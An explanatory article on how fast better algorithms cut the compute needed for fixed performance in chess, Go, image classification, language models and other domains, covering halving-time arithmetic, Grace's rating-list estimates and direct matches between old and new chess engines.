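# Algorithmic Efficiency Doubling Times in Games, Vision and Language Models

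## What a compute-halving time measures

Computer systems improve partly because they run on more and faster hardware, and partly because people find better algorithms. To isolate the gain from algorithms, researchers fix a level of performance, such as a chess rating or a share of photographs labelled correctly, and measure how much compute successive systems need to reach it. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computation uses, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The halving time is how long better algorithms take to cut that number in half. Some papers call it the efficiency doubling time, because a system that needs half the compute for the same result is twice as efficient.

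Published halving times vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports 16 months for programs that classify photographs and 25 days for a system that plays the video game Dota 2. The rating gains for chess programs collected in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) imply a halving time of roughly two and a half years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which models whether AI research could accelerate itself, finds that estimates of efficiency progress still differ by an order of magnitude across sources, and that this input contributes more to the model's uncertainty than all the others combined.

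The spread probably reflects some real differences between fields, but it also comes from differences in what people counted, which dates they covered and which target they used. Those differences in method have to be corrected for before anyone can say that games improved faster than vision or language.

### From a reduction to a halving time

Say a task takes C₀ units of compute at first and C₁ units t months later. The reduction factor is F = C₀ / C₁. Each halving multiplies F by two, so the number of halvings is ln F / ln 2, and the halving time is the elapsed time divided by that number:

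T = t × ln 2 / ln F

For example, if the compute needed for a task fell from 32 units to 4 over 36 months, the reduction factor F would be 8. That is three halvings (32 to 16 to 8 to 4), so the halving time T would be 12 months. A halving time of T months means that compute falls by a factor of 2 to the power 12/T each year.

| Halving time | Reduction factor per year | Share of the compute still needed after a year |
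|---|---|---|
| 25 days | about 25,000 | 0.004% |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 40% |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 50% |
| 16 months | 1.7 | 59% |
| 24 months | 1.4 | 71% |
| 29 months | 1.3 | 75% |

The top row extrapolates the gain from two months of work on Dota 2 to a full year. The largest gain Hernandez and Brown measured on any task was 61-fold, over three years.

The same halving time gives different percentages for the growth in efficiency and the fall in compute needed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, convert a 16-month halving time into growth of about 68% a year in the work each unit of compute does, but the compute needed for a fixed job falls by about 41% a year. Rates in growth models tend to be in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A rate of g log points a year corresponds to a halving time of T = 12 × ln 2 / g months, so Tadepalli's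 central rate of 0.92 is a halving time of about nine months.

### Choices that move the answer

The formula needs only two points, so it returns a halving time whether or not progress between them was steady. In a longer version of the invented example, the task needs 32 units at month 0, 16 at month 30 and 4 at month 36. The formula correctly gives a halving time of 12 months between the first and last points, 30 months between the first two, and 3 months between the last two.

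Halving times are least reliable when calculated over short gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and reached similar performance with around five times less training compute. The formula gives that pair a halving time of about 13 days and a yearly factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. The difference in compute more likely arose because the two companies had been spending their compute differently for a while. A long series of results from many groups averages out such differences, but the 25-day Dota 2 figure rests on a single pair from one laboratory.

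The halving time also depends on the performance threshold, the fixed score, accuracy or rating at which one compares systems of different dates. An old system can usually reach a low threshold with more compute, so the new system's advantage looks modest. At a high threshold the old system may need vastly more compute, or may never reach it, and F becomes very large. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a statistical model of results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For the same data and years, the model implies a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and 0.67 months at 88%.

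The threshold does not always matter much. Hernandez and Brown found halving times of 16 and 17 months for two accuracy levels on ImageNet. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted trends to the compute that later language models needed to match three older ones, and got 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. The performance bands they used for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 partly overlap, so a difference in difficulty can hardly explain the gap between 14.9 and 5.9 months, and sparse data is a better guess.

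Some algorithms also help only at large scale, so F depends on the size of the systems compared. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites a comparison in which the transformer, the network design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, makes the same point about chess, where the measured rate of software progress depends on the hardware the tester picks.

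Measuring compute at a fixed threshold also leaves out the ideas that first made the score possible, because nobody can measure the compute needed for a score until some system reaches it. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up DQN, an early neural network that learned Atari games, until it matched DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. That could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more, and no series that begins with AlphaGo includes that gain. A fixed threshold also doesn't track the best score anyone achieves, which can stay at 75% on a test while the compute needed to score 50% falls every year.

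The last choice is which systems to include. A best-to-date series keeps a system only if it needs less compute than every earlier one, and Hernandez and Brown draw their 16-month line through such systems. VGG-11, a 2014 image network, was ultimately more accurate than AlexNet, the 2012 network that sets their threshold, but it needed about 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so the series excludes it. A trend through every result would describe the typical new system instead of the least compute known to be enough for the task. It would usually be shallower, because many new systems are designed to improve accuracy rather than reduce compute.

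### Three resources

So far "compute" has meant training compute, the compute used once to produce a system, but studies of games often count something else.

One alternative is search compute, which a program uses to examine possible moves during play. Chess programmers count it in positions (nodes) per move. *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, calculates that one rating list allows 36.8 million positions per move, based on four seconds a move at 9.2 million positions a second on the reference machine. The other is the sample, a single step of experience in an environment such as an Atari game. An agent with better sample efficiency needs fewer steps to reach a given score.

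Halving one measure of training, such as the number of samples, does not necessarily halve another, such as compute. Training compute is roughly the number of examples processed times the compute spent on each, and the two factors can move in opposite directions. GoogLeNet, a 2014 image network, reached AlexNet's accuracy in 11 times fewer passes through the training images, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much compute, so total compute fell only 4.3-fold. In game-playing agents, the number of learning steps can rise even as the number of samples falls. If one agent plays 100 million frames and learns from each once, and a later one plays 10 million and learns from each twenty times, the later agent needs a tenth as many samples but twice as many learning steps.

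Training compute can replace search compute in much the same way. A developer can train a chess engine's position evaluator for longer, then have the engine examine fewer positions during the game. If evaluating each position also takes more compute, the drop in the number of positions also overstates the saving in arithmetic.

Inference compute, the compute needed to run a trained model, is the nearest counterpart to search compute outside games. Hernandez and Brown found that the inference compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet halved every 15 months, about the same pace as training compute, though they had very few data points. Tadepalli's preferred estimate for language models is that inference efficiency on graduate-level science questions improves by 1.17 log points a year, a halving time of about seven months. Because this estimate comes from the prices of a small set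 of models, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates from the training side to reach the nine-month figure above. Pooling is a reasonable hedge, but the resulting figure doesn't measure training or inference compute alone.

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites the 16-month compute-halving time for ImageNet alongside a cost figure from the AI Index 2025. The cost of running a model at GPT-3.5's level on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or by half about every three months. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper and sellers compete, so the two numbers do not measure the same thing.

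### Elo, human-normalized scores, scaling laws and Moore's law

The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their expected scores against each other. In the usual convention, a player rated d points higher has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, and a 200-point lead gives 76%.

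Rating lists show how much stronger programs became on given hardware, but the halving formula needs the reduction in compute required to reach a given strength. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, which announced Grace's survey, defines algorithmic progress in the first way, as better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware. Converting Elo gains to a halving time requires knowing how many Elo points a doubling of compute adds. If a doubling adds 60 points and better software adds 30 points a year, two years of software progress are equivalent to one doubling, and the halving time is 24 months. Any error in the number of points per doubling produces a proportional error in the halving time. That number is also not constant. In the Go experiments Grace collected, a doubling added somewhere around 100 points, and the gain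 shrank as compute grew.

Each Atari game has its own scoring, so researchers convert raw scores to a human-normalized score, 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random), where "random" is the score from random play and "human" is the score of a reference player. If random play earns 200 points and the human earns 4,200, an agent with 2,200 is at 50%. An agent that outscores the human is above 100%.

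A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, size or training data. In the simplest form, error = A × C^(−α), so every doubling of compute C shrinks the error by the same proportion. Erdil and Besiroglu, for images, and Ho and colleagues, for text, add the calendar date to formulas of this kind. The halving time is then the number of months in which better algorithms lower the error as much as doubling the compute would. If a year of better algorithms helps as much as quadrupling the compute, the halving time is six months. This method doesn't require two systems of equal quality, but its result depends on the formula being right. Ho and colleagues track model size N and training data D separately. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the rates of improvement add: 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D, where T_C, T_N and T_D are the halving times for compute, model size and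 data. Halving times of 24 months for size and 12 for data would give a halving time of 8 months for compute.

Compute-halving times are usually compared with Moore's law, a doubling of hardware efficiency about every two years, or 11-fold over seven years. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the algorithmic gain since some reference date. If algorithms halved the compute required every two years while chips doubled in efficiency every two years, the effective compute from a constant number of chips would double every year. Moore's law does not include growth in spending on chips, however. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling about every six months in the compute developers use for training, so algorithmic progress can comfortably outpace Moore's law and still contribute less than physical compute to the growth in effective compute.

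### Kinds of evidence

The most direct method is to run or retrain old and new systems and compare the compute each needs to reach the same level. This is laborious, and expensive for large models. An easier method is to estimate the compute of two landmark systems from their published papers. For older chess and Go programs, Grace uses decades of rating lists and subtracts a rough share of the gains for hardware. Atari researchers publish learning curves, which plot score against experience and show how many steps each agent took to reach a given score. Statistical fits to a hundred or more published models cover long periods, but they depend most on an assumed formula.

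Whatever the method, people tend to study problems with a clean benchmark and visible progress. Grace advises treating many of the resulting estimates as optimistic rather than representative.

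## Chess and Go progress inferred from rating lists

Grace's 2013 survey examined how quickly existing algorithms had improved, as a guide to how quickly AI might improve once its progress depends mainly on software. It covers six domains: Boolean satisfiability (SAT), game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. The games are chess and Go, and the survey predates deep-learning Go programs such as AlphaGo.

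### Subtracting the hardware

There are no records of how many hours chess programmers work, so Grace could not relate progress to effort and measured it from results alone. For chess and Go, she took the yearly rise in the best programs' ratings, estimated how much of it faster hardware would have produced with unchanged software, and attributed the rest to better software.

Suppose the best programs gain R Elo points a year, each doubling of compute adds e points, and hardware speed doubles every H years. Hardware then contributes e/H points a year, and software contributes the remainder, S = R − e/H. Software progress therefore halves the compute needed to reach a given rating every e/S years.

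Estimating progress from rating lists requires only published ratings and a few hardware experiments, so nobody has to get a program from 1985 running again. Hernandez and Brown describe the method as crediting software with all the Elo improvement that Moore's law doesn't explain, so any error in the hardware estimate becomes an error in the software estimate. The software estimate also includes gains from rewriting a program to suit bigger computers, which might have been worth little on older machines. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes separate experiments to measure these gains and other software gains.

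### Fifty Elo points a year

Grace estimates that chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. The smoothest series behind this estimate comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which rates programs by playing them against one another. The top rating on its list rose by about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007.

Longer rating series show slower gains. Grace also reports a 1994 calculation by L. Stephen Coles of roughly 40 points a year since 1960. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes a strikingly linear climb from about 1500 points in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3200 in 2011, which works out at 37 or 38 points a year. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compiled a history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found an average gain of 37.6 points a year.

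If hardware accounts for 30 points a year, software accounts for 20 when the total is 50 but only 8 when the total is 38.

The rating lists differ most for the years just before Grace wrote. Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) rates programs on equivalent hardware, and its top rating jumped sharply in 2006 and 2008, both times with a new version of the Rybka engine. On the SSDF list, the top rating jumped only once in roughly the same years, around the end of 2008, and otherwise drifted down as often as up. That jump coincided with SSDF moving some programs from a 1200 MHz Athlon computer to a 2.4 GHz quad-core one, and with Deep Rybka 3 overtaking Rybka 2.3.1, so either change could explain it.

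Grace used the other lists to separate the effect of the new hardware from that of the new engine, Deep Rybka 3. CCRL and the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT) also jumped at around that time, though neither had changed its hardware, so the new engine must have been much stronger. The SSDF jump was roughly 120 points larger than theirs, which is also how much the average program on the SSDF list gained at the time. That suggests the new computers added about 120 points and Deep Rybka 3 added the rest. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measures the same jump against SSDF ratings from 1984 to 2018 and finds it equal to about four years of ordinary progress, in an otherwise very regular trend.

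CEGT's ratings then fell by around 200 points at the start of 2012. The best programs can't have become weaker, because everyone could still run the 2011 versions, so CEGT probably adjusted its method. Graham Banks of CCRL likewise told Grace that the last few jumps in his list most likely came from experiments with the rating method.

The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the starting year. On the CCRL list, the best engine of 2013 was 256 points ahead of the best engine of 2006 with the same number of processors. That is about 37 points a year from software alone, well above the 25 that Grace's long-run figures imply. But virtually all of the gain came in one jump, and a series starting in 2009 would show almost no progress. Progress later resumed, and Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives a top SSDF rating of 3529 in 2019 and 3558 in July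 2020.

### What a doubling of hardware adds

Grace describes the evidence on hardware as very noisy. Ken Thompson ran the oldest experiment in the 1970s, playing versions of his program Belle against each other that differed only in search depth. Each extra level of search added around 200 Elo points for programs rated between 1400 and 2000, and less for stronger ones. In a 1991 book, David Levy and Monroe Newborn estimated that searching one level deeper takes about six times the speed. A sixfold speedup is 2.6 doublings, so Belle gained about 77 points per doubling of speed, at a strength the best programs had reached by about 1980.

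Levy and Newborn also checked the 200-point figure against the historical record. Between 1978 and 1989, the best programs gained 200 points for each extra level of search that faster hardware allowed. Grace finds it implausible that hardware explains the whole gain, since that would mean roughly zero software progress in eleven years. Hardware and software were improving at the same time, so the record alone isn't enough to separate their effects on ratings.

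For newer programs, Grace compared versions of Rybka on the CCRL list. Doubling the number of processors added 30 to 60 points, and moving from a 32-bit to a 64-bit operating system added around 30. She then applied these figures to SSDF's change of computers, which doubled the processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores and introduced a 64-bit system, for a total gain of 120 points. If each doubling of cores adds 30 points, the cores account for 60 and the operating system for 30, which leaves 30 for the doubled speed. If each adds 60, the cores account for all 120. The rule of thumb on chess forums was 60 points for doubling processor speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors.

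The 30-to-60 range comes from adding processors, but calculating a halving time requires the value of extra speed. Halving the arithmetic needed for the same job is like doubling a processor's speed. That helps more than doubling the number of processors because, as Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, chess programs get less than the full benefit of extra cores.

Estimates of the rating gain from speed alone are mostly higher. When IBM's team planned Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, it expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 points, or about 60 per doubling. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) describes experiments in which Robert Hyatt found a gain of about 80 points per doubling for his program, Crafty. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a formula from the developers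 of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, that equates a gain of ΔE Elo points with a speedup of exp(ΔE/142.987). By this formula, doubling the speed adds 142.987 × ln 2, or about 99 points.

### A halving time for chess

Grace gives Elo points for chess and no halving time, so the conversion takes some arithmetic on her figures:

1. Programs gain about 50 points a year, and hardware supplies roughly half, which leaves 25 for software.
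2. A doubling of compute adds 60 points, at the top of the Rybka range.
3. Software therefore achieves 25/60, or about 0.42, of a halving each year.
4. Twelve months divided by 0.42 is about 29 months.

At 30 points per doubling, the same steps give a halving time of 14 months. But if each doubling adds fewer points, hardware also contributes less, so software's share should be larger. If hardware doubles every two years, it supplies 15 of the 50 points gained each year and software supplies the other 35, for a halving time of about 10 months. The table repeats the calculation for other values, keeping the total at 50 points a year.

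| Elo points per doubling | Software's points a year, hardware doubling every 24 months | Halving time | Software's points a year, hardware doubling every 18 months | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 10 months | 30 | 12 months |
| 40 | 30 | 16 months | 23 | 21 months |
| 60 | 20 | 36 months | 10 | 72 months |
| 80 | 10 | 96 months | less than 0 | none |

The 29-month figure isn't in the table because it assumes that hardware supplies exactly half the gain. At 60 rating points per doubling, that requires hardware performance to double only every 29 months. This is slower than Moore's law but close to the 26-month doubling time that Thompson and colleagues found for the compute used by chess programs, which grew by 38% a year.

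The bottom row can't be right for every program, because engines did get stronger on fixed hardware. When Hyatt ran a 1995 version of Crafty against one from about 15 years later on the same machine, the newer version was 360 points stronger. That is 24 points a year, close to the 25 that Grace's estimate implies. At Hyatt's 80 points per doubling of speed, 360 points equal 4.5 halvings of the compute needed for a given strength, or one every 40 months. Computers became about a thousand times faster over those years, which VandeWettering counts as 800 points, so software supplied roughly a third of the combined gain. Hyatt thought both figures were too large but expected their ratio to hold. Negative values in the table probably mean that the rated programs ran on hardware that improved more slowly than Moore's law, or that the points gained per doubling differ between engines and decades.

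Grace's main conclusion, that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, also implies a halving time without using Elo points. If the gains were equal, algorithms halved the compute needed as fast as hardware doubled the compute available, which is every 18 to 24 months. If algorithmic gains were half as large, halving took twice as long, or 36 to 48 months. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the 50 to 100% figure but gives it low confidence, and says that its staff had not recently examined the question.

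### Go

Go players measure strength in stones, the number of extra stones a weaker player needs on the board at the start to make a game even. Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades.

Early evidence of progress in Go comes from the Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000. The winning program then played strong teenagers with a handicap in its favor, for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. The handicap that programs needed to win fell by slightly less than one stone a year, but unevenly. It dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point it stayed the same for three years. Later, the program Zen19 gained close to one rank a year against people on the KGS Go Server, an online Go site.

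Neither source holds the hardware constant. Programmers could use any computer they liked on KGS, and tended to bring more powerful ones to more important competitions. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned that estimates of programs' strength from before they played on KGS are poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments.

Grace estimates the value of hardware from experiments that let a Go program play out more random continuations of the game before each move. A doubling added about 100 Elo points, with diminishing gains. All the programs tested relied on random playouts, and Thompson and colleagues date Monte Carlo tree search, the algorithm behind modern playout programs, to 2006. There is therefore no measurement of what a doubling was worth to the older programs that account for most of the three decades. One of the experiments, run in 2008 with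 the programs MoGo and FatMan, also used the small 9×9 board instead of the standard 19×19.

Grace gives no conversion from stones to Elo points, so the halving time for Go depends on the conversion assumed. If a stone is worth 100 Elo points, programs gained 100 points a year. Hardware doubled every two years, and at 100 points per doubling it supplied 50 points a year, with software supplying the other 50. Software therefore took two years to match one doubling of compute, which gives a halving time of 24 months. The halving time would be 48 months at 75 points per stone and 12 months at 150. The 100-point assumption is roughly consistent with Thompson and colleagues, who convert ranks to Elo with the European Go Federation's scale and find an average gain of 84 points a year from the 1970s on.

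The bigger uncertainty is hardware. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power of Go systems has doubled about once a year since 1990, twice as fast as the calculation above assumes. At 100 points per doubling, hardware would account for the entire gain of 100 points a year. Their data include the supercomputers that MoGo used in 2008 and the much larger systems behind AlphaGo, so they probably overstate the growth up to 2013. Still, subtracting only Moore's law growth probably credits software with some gains that came from using bigger machines.

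### How much to credit to computing power

Thompson and colleagues attribute much more of the progress to hardware. They fitted separate lines relating performance to the logarithm of computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained 49 to 94% of the variation in performance, with 88% for chess and 49% for Go. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, or about 73 and 74 points per doubling.

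Thompson and colleagues argue that the link between computing power and performance is causal. Engineers in these fields run experiments in which more computing improves results, and their employers have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that basis. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't establish how much of the historical improvement computing power produced. Software improved during the same years, and a line fitted with computing power as its only input attributes to it the effects of anything that rose along with it. Levy and Newborn's reading of the 1980s had the same problem. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they say that computing power's share implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it.

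The percentages also measure how closely individual programs follow the line, not the share of progress that came from computing power. For Go, 74 points per doubling of computing power, at just under one doubling a year, comes to about 71 points a year. That is 85% of the average gain of 84 points a year, even though computing power explains only 49% of the variation. The comparison is rough because the rating trend starts in the 1970s and the computing data in 1990. For chess, the same calculation gives 34 of 37.6 points a year. That would leave under 4 points a year for software, far less than Crafty gained on a fixed machine.

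Thompson and colleagues measure computing power for chess in positions examined per second, which depends on the code as well as the processor. Regan describes how programmers began storing each type of piece as a 64-bit number, so that a program could update a rook's possible moves in two machine cycles. Better code like this raises the number of positions per second, so it would appear in the regression as more computing power.

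Estimates of halving times should use the rating gain from doubling compute, measured in experiments that change the hardware and keep the program fixed, as Grace's mostly do. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which tests engines directly, attributes 30 to 50% of recent chess progress to compute, much closer to Grace's estimate of half than to 88%.

### Domains that improved faster than games

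Games were not the fastest-improving domain in Grace's survey. The table compares her results as halving times. She reports the yearly doubling in mixed integer programming directly, and the other halving times are calculated from her figures.

| Problem | Gain from algorithms | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT competitions | 5–15% less time a year | 2007–2011 | 4 to 14 years |
| Chess | about 25 Elo points a year | four decades | about 29 months |
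| Go | about half a stone a year | three decades | about 24 months, at 100 Elo points a stone |
| Simulations of spin systems in physics | 10 million-fold | 1970–1995 | about 13 months |
| Mixed integer programming | speed doubled yearly | 1991–2007 | 12 months |

Mixed integer programming means finding the best value of a linear formula when some of the variables must be whole numbers, as in deciding how many trucks to send where. Its figure comes from a test of successive versions of the commercial solver CPLEX on 1,852 real-world problems, apparently all at one time and on the same hardware. This comparison is cleaner than any rating list, although the choice of problems still affects the result.

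The yearly doubling doesn't seem to have lasted. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison of solvers from around 2001 and 2020, in which better algorithms made mixed integer programming about 50 times faster, a halving time of about 40 months. Linear programming, where all the variables can take fractional values, became only 9 times faster, a halving time of about six years. These speedups also leave out much of the progress on the hardest problems. In a recent benchmark, 62% of the problems once took more than 24 hours and now take 104 seconds on average.

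SAT is the slowest row, though Grace's tables show faster progress than her summary. On industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions, the best solving time fell by 19% a year, a halving time of about 3.3 years, compared with 5 to 15% a year in the summary. Progress was faster on harder problems, with times improving by 9% a year for those that had taken under a second and 24% for those that had taken over 100 seconds. Ho and colleagues describe a later test in which 2019 SAT solvers on 1999-era computers solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s did on 2019 computers, so better software contributed about as much as better hardware over those two decades.

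Grace couldn't estimate a rate for the other two domains. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but the computing time used for the records also grew about ten-thousand-fold, and she couldn't tell how much of the progress came from hardware. In machine learning, she found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, which can't be converted to compute without knowing how accuracy depends on compute.

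To limit the effect of selection, Grace trusts competitions more than retrospective studies, and problems chosen early more than problems chosen after some progress. SAT shows how large the difference can be. The competition problems improved by 19% a year, but João Marques-Silva, who picked problems to illustrate how fast solvers had improved, listed one that took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. (The hardware is unclear, though no two years of faster computers could explain a gain of that size.)

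The two fastest rows in the table, physics simulation and mixed integer programming, are weaker evidence than the chess row. The physics figures come from a report that argued for funding large-scale simulation, and mixed integer programming drew attention because its solvers had sped up so much. Chess rating lists like SSDF's recorded results year by year, before anyone knew what the trend would be. People chose to study chess partly because it is easy to measure, and Grace expects easily measured abilities to improve faster. That would bias the chess rate upward too, but probably by less than choosing a problem after its dramatic speedup.

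## Old and new chess engines matched at equal strength

Testers can play an old engine against a new one on the same machine and give the old engine more time per move until the two score evenly. This avoids relying on an uncertain estimate of how much strength a hardware doubling adds. If the old engine needs 32 times as long, better software has cut the search compute needed for that level of play by a factor of 32.

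### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

In July 2021 a LessWrong user called hippke ran this comparison on Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, with about 100 played at each time setting. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. A factor of 32 is five halvings, which over eight years gives a halving time of about 19 months, and the uncertainty in the ratio barely changes this figure.

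A second check fixed the number of positions per move instead of the time. Stockfish 3 with 10 million positions matched Stockfish 13 with 375,000, a ratio of about 27 and a halving time of 20 months, but this check used only ten games.

Matching the engines directly is more informative than converting their rating gap into compute, because the gap depends on which ratings are used. Stockfish 13 is 379 points ahead of Stockfish 3 on the CCRL list, but 631 points ahead in the Stockfish team's own tests, which play new versions against old ones and so inflate the differences. *Estimating Idea Production* converts Elo into compute with the Stockfish developers' formula, which would turn those gaps into 14-fold and 82-fold reductions in compute.

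To split the progress between hardware and software, hippke compared processors that cost under $1,000 in 2013 and 2021. Stockfish examined 10 million positions a second on the 2013 chip and 78 million on the 2021 chip, roughly eight times as many. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. That is 50% of the 379-point gap or 30% of the 631-point gap, so hippke attributes 30 to 50% of the progress to compute and 50 to 70% to algorithms.

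These shares probably understate software's contribution. CCRL's 379-point gap excludes gains from faster computers, so the 189 points from hardware should be added to it. Upgrading both the computer and the engine would have gained about 568 points, a third of them from the computer. Using the 631-point gap instead, the computer's share is 23%. Measured in compute, software contributed five doublings and hardware three, so software's share is a little over 60%.

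### How the hardware level changes the ratio

The ratio also depends on the level of compute at which the engines are compared. Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches to show how much of the gain comes from adapting to faster machines.

In the first match, the old engine runs on the hardware of its own time, and the tester cuts the new engine's compute until the two are equally strong. This measures improvement at the task the old engine's programmers were working on, but understates it if people later stopped optimizing for small machines. In the second match, the new engine runs on new hardware, and the tester raises the old engine's compute until it catches up. This ratio also includes the new engine's adaptation to newer hardware. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine needs 100 times less compute in the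 first match and 10,000 times less in the second. He offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment, preferably with Fritz, the 1995 world champion program, as the old engine.

The two ratios can differ because extra compute adds less strength to an engine that already has a lot of it. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke repeatedly played Stockfish 8, a 2016 version, against a copy of itself with half the thinking time. The matches started at 17.5 million positions per move, where CCRL rated the engine 3302. The table groups the twelve halvings in sets of four.

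| Positions per move | Elo points lost | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 97 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 403 | 101 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 899 | 225 |

The individual results are noisy, with one halving lowering the rating by 53 points and the next by 175, but the overall trend is clear. It also greatly affects estimates from rating lists. Grace's long-run figure for software gains, 25 points a year, implies a halving time of 12 months at the exchange rate in the first row and 48 months at the rate in the second.

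The curve also varies by engine. Doubling compute still gained Houdini 3, a 2013 engine, 70 points at up to about 4 million positions per move, but Stockfish 8's gain fell below 70 points at around 1 million. Hippke suggests that developers tune engines for the conditions they care about. The most respected competitions give each engine minutes or hours, and even the quick games developers use for testing allow a few million positions per move. Hippke thinks nobody optimizes engines for less than that. Engines built around neural networks may need large computers even more. One of them, Leela Chess Zero, gains slightly more than conventional engines from extra compute and performs worse with very little.

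Hippke then tried a much older opponent, Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the mid-1990s. Stockfish 13 won all 1,000 games of a first run, too one-sided a result to measure the gap. When each engine searched 17.5 million positions per move, Rebel managed 18 draws and no wins in 1,911 games, a deficit of 941 ± 63 rating points. Hippke next cut Stockfish's compute until the engines were about equal, with Rebel at 16 million positions per move and Stockfish at 20,000. Over roughly 25 years, this 800-fold ratio means the compute needed for equal strength halved every 31 months.

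Hippke also matched Fritz against Stockfish 8 on old hardware, which gave a smaller ratio. According to Christiano's later summary in a comment, modern algorithms would have won the 1995 championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, while modern hardware would have saved far more than a factor of 1,000. A 50-fold saving over 20 years is a halving time of 43 months. Christiano added that algorithms matter more than hardware if the target is 2015 strength, because nobody can realistically scale a 1995 engine up that far.

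A much higher ratio appears in *Software vs hardware* (2022), a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess. One poster relays a Stockfish developer's estimate that Stockfish 2, from around 2010, would need over 4,000 times longer on the best processor of its day than Stockfish 14.1 would on the best of 2022 to produce analysis of similar strength. The developer attributes a factor of 400 to software and 10 to hardware. The thread includes no match results to support the estimate, so the estimate deserves less weight than hippke's tests.

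| Engines compared | Years apart | Compute ratio | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz and Stockfish 8, at 1995 strength | about 20 | 50 | 43 months |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13, with Rebel on modern compute | about 25 | 800 | 31 months |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, in fast games | 8 | 32 | 19 months |
| Stockfish 2 and Stockfish 14.1, developer's estimate | about 11 | 400 | 15 months |

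The first two rows are close to the pair of matches Christiano wanted, and the 16-fold difference between them is the kind that adaptation to bigger computers would produce. But the two rows use different engines, and Stockfish 13 has a neural network that Stockfish 8 lacks, so adaptation may explain only part of the difference. The halving times in the last two rows may be shorter because software progress sped up after 2010, or because people compare recent engines at higher compute levels.

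### Why estimates of hardware's share disagree

Tom Adamczewski (2022), in *The relative importance of hardware and software progress*, attributes far more of the progress in chess to hardware than hippke does. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he studied how chess engines improved at a fixed clock speed and found hardware roughly twice as important as software, though later in their paper they describe hardware's lead in chess as slight. They don't say which years or engines he compared, but other chess tests show how much such choices can change the split between hardware and software.

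The share of chess progress attributed to compute depends partly on which engine is used to measure the gain from better hardware. Rebel scored 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium and would score about 2689 on a modern machine, so a nearly 200-fold increase in compute would add about 274 points. Hippke attributes the remaining 941 points between Rebel and Stockfish 13 to software, which leaves compute with 23% of the 1,215-point total. The hardware gain could instead be measured with the newer engine, by installing it before upgrading the computer. Stockfish 8 lost 325 points when its compute fell 128-fold and 500 when it fell 256-fold, so a 200-fold increase is worth more to it than to Rebel. If Stockfish 13 behaves similarly, compute accounts for 27 to 41% of the same total.

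The choice of engines matters as much. In Hyatt's test of Crafty, which VandeWettering describes, software accounted for roughly a third of the gain. But by 2010 the best engine was Rybka 4, which was over 300 points stronger than Crafty. Chess programmers discussing the test, reportedly with Hyatt's agreement, added those points to the software total. This brought it to 677, against 800 for hardware, and raised software's share to nearly half.

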